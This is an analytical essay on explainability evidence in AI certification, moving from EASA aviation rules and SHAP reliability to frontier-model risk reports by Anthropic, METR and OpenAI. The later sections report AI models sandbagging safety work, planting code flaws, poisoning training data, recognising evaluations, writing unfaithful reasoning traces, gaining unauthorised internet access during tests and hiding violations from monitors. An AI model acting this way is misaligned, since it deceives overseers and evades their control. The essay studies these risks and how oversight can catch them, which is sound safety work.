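The EU AI Act requires EASA to build the Act's demands on high-risk systems into aviation rules. EASA took the first step in November 2025 with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The public had three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

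The specifications are general, and explainability is one of several elements. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second proposal will link the specifications to existing aviation rules, and that requirements will vary with the AI's authority and its effect on safety. Until that proposal is final, the developer of an undercarriage system will know roughly what subjects to cover but not exactly how the new specifications will combine with existing cockpit rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that EASA was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

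EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems, whose users may be elsewhere or absent. The 2024 paper had already noted that a fully autonomous system needs no end-user explanation because it has no end user, but engineers and investigators would still need explanations.

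*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of the proposed issue, reports that the issue keeps the division between the two audiences. It also reports that EASA deals with the loss of traceability in learned models by accepting a "proxy", a precise description of the conditions the system can handle. An assessor can then confirm that the undercarriage system was within its declared speeds and heights when it acted. This is useful and easier to check than an explanation, but a system can respond to the wrong input even when it is well within those conditions.

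EASA (2026) summarised its position for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. It holds that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context", and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since operators may trust a system too much or too little. EASA suggests questions that authorities can ask developers, including how they have dealt with alerts, explanations, override and training, but does not suggest asking how they know that the explanations are correct.

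### What has changed since the 2021 white paper

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) listed explainability among seven main challenges and reported that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking. The group included engineers from Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault and the French railway company SNCF. They considered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, which is about the easiest case to certify.

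EASA knew this work well. Guillaume Soudain, who wrote the 2024 concept paper, was one of the white paper's reviewers, and the concept paper cites the white paper on what different users need from explanations. Under EXP-17, a developer is supposed to demonstrate the missing ability. This is some progress, because developers now have to address validity openly, but the objective does not provide the missing method.

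Since 2021, researchers have learned more about how explanations fail. An assessor can use the planted-fault experiments and the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues to identify which claims to distrust, but neither provides a procedure for confirming that a particular explanation is right.

### Fifteen experts on explanations in certification

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) asked whether explanations belong in certification, interviewing 15 people who know both fields by video between January and March 2024. They excluded two others who lacked the expertise. The participants all came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland or lived there permanently, and the team recruited them through its own contacts. The team withheld the participants' industries to protect their anonymity, so their views may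 not represent aviation.

The experts fell into two main camps. One expected explanations to have little influence on certification, either because performance thresholds would be enough or because explanation methods could never be robust and complete enough for complex systems. The other saw explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has a given property. Experts who had used explanations successfully were more often in the second camp. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds some of them is worth having even if nobody can score it.

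Fresz and colleagues summarise each interview in an appendix. The summaries differ clearly between experts who were active researchers on explanation methods and those who were not.

| Expected influence on certification | Active researchers on explanation methods | Other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medium to high | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 |
| Low to medium | 0 | 3 |
| Low | 0 | 3 |

All five researchers expected at least a medium influence, compared with four of the other ten experts. The researchers may know better what the methods can do, or they may overestimate them, but the sample is too small to tell. The most optimistic expert pointed to the theoretical guarantees of methods such as integrated gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues derived their impossibility result partly from one of those guarantees, that the scores add up to the total difference in output.

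The experts had mixed experience with explanations in practice. Explanations had revealed errors in an image application and bias in a text application, and had led one team to new groupings in its data that specialists found sensible. Two experts reported failures with time series (measurements taken one after another). In one case, the methods could not detect features that depended on frequency. This matters for aviation because a fault may change the frequency of an engine's vibration. SHAP was commonly used because it is free and easy to run, although the experts knew about its criticisms.

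Nearly all the experts agreed that explainability cannot truly be measured, now or in the future, or that measuring it would at least require user studies. One added that such studies are hard to evaluate because users differ so much. A user study could test only part of what EASA asks for. It could show whether pilots understand a message about the undercarriage, as EXP-11 requires, but not whether the network responded to distance or to the flaps, because pilots cannot tell that from the message.

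The experts also wanted clear requirements with specific metrics, so that companies would know when they had done enough. If these requirements apply to narrower properties, they can be reconciled with the experts' view that explainability cannot be measured. For example, a tester can measure how often a method's ranking changes between runs, or how many planted faults it exposes, even though giving a model an overall explainability score of 0.8 would not mean much.

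One expert thought certification might have to change from enforcing fixed safety thresholds to assessing whether an AI system is expected to reduce injuries overall. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's proposed third issue contains a limited version of this idea. If a developer shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, the system's required assurance level could be lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Under such a rule, explanations would matter less than evidence about outcomes, but collecting that evidence could take many years because serious accidents are so rare in aviation.

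### Evidence that is wrong without anyone's fault

Two of the experts raised a more basic problem than measurement, which is that certifiers have no process for checking whether a manufacturer's evidence is correct. They check whether the evidence conforms to the relevant standard and presume that it describes the actual product. Fresz and colleagues point out that this presumption may fail for explanations even when the manufacturer is honest.

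When a test report records that a conventional undercarriage locks into place within 12 seconds, a certifier checks that the engineers followed the required procedure. If the figure is wrong, somebody misread a timer, used a faulty one or lied. A SHAP chart that gives distance as the main reason an AI system lowers the wheels can misrepresent the network even if the engineers run the software exactly as its manual requires, copy the chart accurately and file it under the right objective. A certifier who checked only for conformity would not detect the error.

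Manufacturers can also shape explanations deliberately, by choosing or altering methods until the result looks reassuring.

Conventional evidence also depends on imperfect instruments, but engineers can check those against a better reference, such as a more accurate clock for a timer. An explanation method has no such reference for the model under examination. The nearest substitute is to plant faults and test whether the method finds them, but this check is weaker because finding one kind of fault is little evidence that the method will find another.

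A third expert said that certifiers of ordinary software assume that one test case can stand for a whole class of similar cases, and that competent programmers do not produce completely unpredictable errors. Neither assumption is safe for a learned model, because nobody programmed its decisions and the network may respond quite differently to two inputs that look alike to an engineer. The first problem also affects explanations. A chart that accurately explains the model's decision on one runway approach may be wrong for the next, even if both approaches look the same to a pilot. The expert recommended writing such assumptions down, which developers of ordinary software often fail to do.

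Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which is hardly possible with current methods. Or certifiers could examine how the manufacturer produced each explanation, which would require detailed knowledge of AI and explanation methods.

A manufacturer who cannot guarantee that each explanation is correct can still plant faults of a stated kind and report what share of them the explanation method exposed. Certifiers already know how to assess this evidence because it is an ordinary test result that others can reproduce.

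### What an assessor could ask for

EASA leaves developers to work out how to satisfy EXP-17. For the undercarriage system, an assessor could ask for four things.

| Item | What the developer would submit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | "Within the approved conditions, the flap setting alone does not make the system lower the wheels" | Other unwanted influences |
| The settings | Method, software version, reference data, number of samples and a digital fingerprint of the model | Whether the method suits this model |
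| Stability | Results from repeated runs and from slightly altered inputs | Whether a stable result is right |
| Known faults | Results on copies of the model trained to rely on the flaps, and on sound copies | Faults that nobody thought to plant |

The claim comes first because it determines what the other items have to show. An assessor can check a claim about the flaps, but not the claim that "the model is explainable". The claim about the flaps also makes clear that the evidence doesn't cover the effect of other things, such as a faulty speed sensor.

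The settings of an explanation method can change its results. SHAP, for example, scores each input by comparing a case with reference data. If a landing is compared with flights at cruising altitude, distance from the runway will probably get a high score, since it is one of the most obvious differences between cruising and landing. If the landing is compared with other approaches at the same distance, the score will be close to zero. Both scores could be correct for the comparison made, but an assessor who does not know the reference data cannot tell which comparison that was.

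Some of the experts had seen methods give results that nobody could reproduce. Part of this is ordinary sampling error, which a developer can measure. Suppose the true scores for distance and flaps are 0.30 and 0.27, and the random error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.028$$

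The true difference is 0.03, so about one run in seven would rank the flaps above distance. Taking four times as many samples would halve the error in each score and cut this to about one run in 60. Fresz and colleagues suggest attaching confidence estimates to explanations, and a range around each score would at least show the assessor that the order is uncertain. If the reference is badly chosen, more samples would make the wrong scores look more precise without correcting them.

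To create the known faults, the developer could train some copies of the network on data altered so that the flap setting always predicts the lowering of the wheels, and other copies on data in which it does not. As in the X-ray experiments, the developer should confirm each planted fault directly, here by changing the flap setting and running the copy.

That confirming test would also work on the real network, and would support the claim about the flaps more directly than the explanation does.

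How much checking an explanation needs therefore depends on its role in the safety case. EASA applies a similar principle to AI-based tools that approved organisations use in their work. A tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output without such checks. The same reasoning applies to explanation software, even when it is not AI. If the developer used a SHAP chart only to choose which inputs to vary in the simulator, an assessor can ignore the chart and examine the simulator results. If the chart is the only support for the claim, the assessor should ask for all four items and ask why the developer did not run the simulator test.

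## Frontier language models: reasoning traces and internal evidence in risk reports

An undercarriage system has a single job, so an assessor can narrow a claim about it to a single input. A frontier language model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, writes software, helps with research and answers questions on any subject. Its developer cannot list the situations it will face, but still has to argue that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers use two kinds of explanation in these arguments: the reasoning trace that the model writes and an analysis of its internal activity.

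Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a series of such arguments, and its estimate of the risk has gradually risen. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from models in use in summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. In an April 2026 update on a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

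### A hazard defined by reasons

The August report covers three threats: misaligned models, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument about misalignment depends most on explanations. Anthropic considers a scenario in which a model with powerful access to an organisation's systems tampers with them or with the organisation's decisions, making serious harm more likely later. It lists eight ways this could happen, such as holding back effort on safety research, planting weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of future models.

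In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz quotes the definition of misalignment, which applies to computations inside the model. A computation is misaligned if it influences the output, or could, and if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. The definition does not require that anyone be able to observe the computation.

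A model that deletes a failed test result may have made an honest mistake by misreading an instruction, or it may be misaligned and have deleted the result to make the results look better. The deletion is the same in both cases, so an engineer needs a faithful explanation to decide whether it counts as an instance of the hazard, whereas a railway engineer counts a missed obstacle whatever the reason for it.

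The definition also narrows the hazard being assessed. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the possible causes of harm, but the August threat model excludes honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects that much of the damage in recent incidents at OpenAI was incidental to the models' goals. An argument that covers only misaligned computations would leave out some of that damage, however good its evidence.

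### Three risks with three factors each

The essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reconstructs the argument. Anthropic divides misalignment into known kinds, which it has reason to think exist, and unknown kinds. It divides the severe unknown kinds into pervasive ones, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent ones, which would appear only in particular circumstances. The total risk is then

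$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k\,h_k\,u_k \;+\; R_{\text{unlisted}} \;+\; R_{\text{engineered}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the chance that misalignment of kind *k* occurs, $h_k$ the expected harm if it does, and $u_k$ the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The last two terms cover pathways that the list of eight omits and misalignment that somebody created on purpose.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
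|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but helps only if someone can estimate the factors. Because the ratings are words such as "low" and "somewhat low", readers cannot multiply them and compare the result with a threshold, as safe.trAIn's assessors could have done with a 1% failure rate.

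The factors also depend on each other, because several of them rely on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term to mean the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and restrain its models. If Claim 1 is false, the absence of evidence for misalignment is much less informative.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose unknown pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring and safeguards would miss 30% of the harm. The product is 0.3%. If Claim 1 is false, the chance might be 10% and the missed share 90%, which gives 9%. Someone who is 90% confident in Claim 1 should then use

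$$0.9 \times 0.3\% + 0.1 \times 9\% \approx 1.2\%$$

This is about four times the original figure, and roughly three quarters of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong. A reader who examined each factor separately could easily miss this.

### What the eight claims rest on

The entries in the four columns below are an interpretation based on the accounts by Mowshowitz and in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic does not sort its evidence this way.

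| Claim | Behaviour tests | Reasoning traces | Internal activity | Limited capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong covert capabilities are unlikely | Yes | Yes | Supporting | Yes |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Yes | Yes | Supporting | Through Claim 1 |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Yes | Through Claim 1 | Through Claim 1 | Through Claim 1 |
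| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Yes, but weaker | Through Claim 1 | Through Claim 1 | Yes |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds in Claims 2 and 4 | Tests of monitoring | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6. They are somewhat likely to do so for the kind in Claim 3 | Little | Through Claim 1 | No | Through Claim 1 |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | No | No | No | Partly |
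| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | No | No | No | Partly, plus a judgement about motives |

No claim rests on internal activity alone. Most of the weight falls on tests of behaviour and on the models' limits.

The evidence for Claim 1 is that models did badly in tests of four abilities: reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving things out of the trace, disguising actions, and acting selectively. This is an inability argument, a type that Lee and colleagues trace to earlier work on frontier safety cases. An obvious gap is that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and fail them on purpose. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

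Four points support Claim 3. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment. Nothing in the new models' training seems likely to have produced it. Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests that give a model the opportunity to misbehave, did not find it. Finally, Anthropic deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and their bad behaviour was not subtle.

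Like the experiments with planted faults, this last support covers only faults as obvious as the planted ones. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes it as weak by itself but the four supports together as reasonable. The four are not fully independent, though, because an undetected fault in earlier models could have passed the same assessment.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about context-dependent misalignment, but with less confidence. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so. Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion is probably true but finds little support for it beyond Anthropic's experience.

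Claim 5 partly reverses this reasoning. A model that wanted to cause serious harm would probably have to try several times, some attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors activity, and staff would detect at least one and respond. Each step is plausible, but the third did poorly when tested against Anthropic's own records.

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to run without an internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a further set, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator. That set contained a fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

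Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar severity. Finding all four is a useful check on the search, but it shows with 95% confidence only that the search finds at least 47% of such incidents, since $0.47^4 \approx 0.05$. Even that assumes the incidents are independent, but all four came from tests that the same partner had built.

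### Do reasoning traces mention what influenced the answer?

Anthropic's Claims 1, 2 and 5 depend on the traces being reasonably faithful. For example, Anthropic argues that known misbehaviour came from models trying too hard to complete their tasks. Actions alone rarely establish a motive, so someone has to read the reasoning or look inside the network.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning traces mention a known influence on the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint had changed the answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its trace in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader of the trace would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that a hint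 had produced it.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse, and looked for models that systematically gave the same answer to both. When a model does this, at least one of its two arguments must be a rationalisation. They found this pattern in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

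The same model therefore looks unreliable in one experiment and nearly perfect in the other, because the tests measure different failures. Paired questions expose an undisclosed influence only if it makes the model contradict itself, and a hint that pushes every answer the same way for a consistent reason may not. An assessor who reads that a model's traces are "99% faithful" should ask which test produced the figure. All these models are also old now, so the rates may not apply to the ones in Anthropic's August report.

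More recently, The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on 16 evaluations in which Anthropic's analysis of internal activity found signs that models recognized they were being tested, which their written text mostly did not mention. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case from the August report in which a trace looked harmless but the internal analysis did not.

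### Why incomplete traces are still useful

A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, because copying an answer takes no working out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that took several steps to decode. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports that the models then nearly always wrote out the steps. This supports the claim that if a plan is too complicated for a model to work out silently, parts of it will probably appear in the trace, which is a narrower claim than that traces are faithful in general. Anthropic therefore tests how well models reason without writing.

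Some evidence suggests that the text of reasoning traces affects what models do. The Decoder describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took more covert actions when researchers removed remarks about being tested from the traces, and fewer when they added such remarks. By contrast, the driving model AutoVLA hardly changed its path when researchers reversed its stated reason. The 2025 study shows that the remarks matter where they appear, but it did not test influences that the model leaves out.

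Volume helps as well. A clinician has one explanation for one patient, whereas a developer can search millions of traces for any sign of a problem. Suppose a hidden preference affects many answers and the model mentions it in only 2% of them. A reviewer who reads 200 affected traces has a chance of

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$$

of seeing it at least once. A mention rate that would be useless for explaining a single decision can be good enough to discover that the preference exists. The calculation fails if the model never mentions that kind of influence, because then no number of traces will help.

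Training can make a model more likely to leave its real reasons out of its trace. If developers reward or penalise what it writes there, it may learn to give acceptable reasons without changing what it does. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic disclosed exposing reasoning to this kind of grading "quite a lot". Training records are therefore part of an assessor's evidence about faithfulness, and a trace deserves more weight if the developer never graded the model's reasoning.

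A clean reasoning trace, like a clean saliency map, supports a safety claim only to the extent that the developer can show that a problem would have appeared in it.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Anthropic assesses its models' alignment before release, and its February *Risk Report* (2026) presented the results as a main claim. Good behaviour in such tests is weaker evidence if the model detected that it was being tested. In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gave this as its main disagreement with Anthropic. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, gives developers a way to look for signs that a model detected a test even when its output does not mention it.

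Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for this. At each point in its computation, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, called an activation. An NLA translates an activation into text and back:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

Both halves of the NLA start as copies of the model under study. The first half reads the activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The second half receives only the description and reconstructs the activation as $\hat{h}$. If $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation. This check is an advantage over a reasoning trace, because nobody has a comparable way to test whether a trace matches the computation.

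The descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" and "safety evaluation context". Test recognition measured this way exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In most of them, the model almost never said it was in a test.

Whether 5% is a problem depends on where it occurs. Assume, for simplicity, that a model which recognises a test always behaves well. The tests then show a rate of bad behaviour equal to

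$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times (1 - r)$$

where *r* is the share of scenarios recognised among those in which the model would otherwise have misbehaved. If *r* is 5%, a true rate of 2% appears as 1.9%, and the error hardly matters. If *r* is 90%, it appears as 0.2%. The overall recognition rate could be about 5% in both cases. Developers should therefore worry most about recognition in the scenarios that tempt a model most strongly, which may also be the most artificial ones.

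The measurement has its own uncertainties. A description can include invented details that do not spoil the reconstruction. The two halves might also come to rely on quirks of wording that mean nothing to a human reader. An activation can also contain information that the model never uses, so a description that mentions a test does not prove that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour.

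Developers can check some of this by comparing evaluations with ordinary conversations. If NLA descriptions mention tests in 5% of cases in an evaluation, that is weak evidence that the model recognized the test when the rate for real users' requests is 4%, but much stronger evidence when that rate is 0.1%. Developers could also tell the model that it is in a test and count how often the descriptions mention it. To find out whether recognition affects the model's behavior, they would have to weaken the internal pattern and run the evaluation again, much as OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the traces.

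Mowshowitz finds the NLA evidence for Claim 1 somewhat reassuring, which seems about right because the evidence partly addresses the worry that models fail capability tests on purpose. Lee and colleagues likewise treat mechanistic evidence, drawn from a model's internals, as one of seven families of evidence, alongside test results, expert judgement and field data.

### METR's review of October 2026

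METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the August argument about misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July.

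Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight than Anthropic did to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

METR's agreement with the rating is a much weaker endorsement than it seems. If the conclusion rests mainly on the models' limited capability, METR accepted it without accepting most of the evidence about their motives, including the evidence from explanations. Limited capability is also the reason that will fail first, because each new model can invalidate it, and Anthropic would then need the evidence that METR found inadequate. The doubt about the methods is just as important, because the reader learns very little from a procedure that would return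 "low" whether the risk was low or high.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an external review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so. The report does include a review by Claude, which raises the valid concern that developers who know how they will measure a model may end up shaping it to suit the measurement. However, no assessor would treat Claude as independent of its developer.

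### What outsiders can trace

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. However, the internal version of the risk report contained examples missing from the public one, and after seeing them METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An outsider can trace the conclusion that "the risk is low" to Claim 5, and from there to the published description of the monitoring, but the examples that would weaken the link are missing. The outsider knows that such examples exist only because METR's review disclosed it, and cannot judge how serious they are.

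Two METR reviews from November concern AI research rather than misalignment, but they show how wider access can produce less public evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions, say that redactions had occurred, and publish a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

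*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what a redaction can hide. The public report stated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader would have inferred that the speedup was well below 2.

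Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping secret the methods that competitors could copy, but a weaker case for leaving out how close an estimate came to a threshold. A public report could list every withheld item with its digital fingerprint, the claim it bears on, whether it strengthens or weakens that claim, and who outside the company has seen it. METR's table does some of this.

### OpenAI's safety cases

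OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, it introduced safety cases, which are a similar kind of argument. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

OpenAI's approach differs from Anthropic's report mainly in timing, because OpenAI ties its argument to the decision itself, as rail and medical developers do. Anthropic's August report described the situation on 15 July, a month before publication, and by then its staff were already heavily using Model 2, its most capable internal model. The report can inform the next decision but came too late to prevent that one, although Anthropic also describes a separate review before internal use. A review like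 OpenAI's is effective only if it can stop a model, and outsiders can judge its quality only if OpenAI publishes the cases or lets independent assessors report on them.

The two companies also emphasize different evidence. OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An assessor can check the last claim by issuing orders at random times and measuring the delay, without knowing anything about the model's reasons. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. Staff need some sign that the model is doing something wrong to decide when to give it, and they may look for that sign first in the trace.
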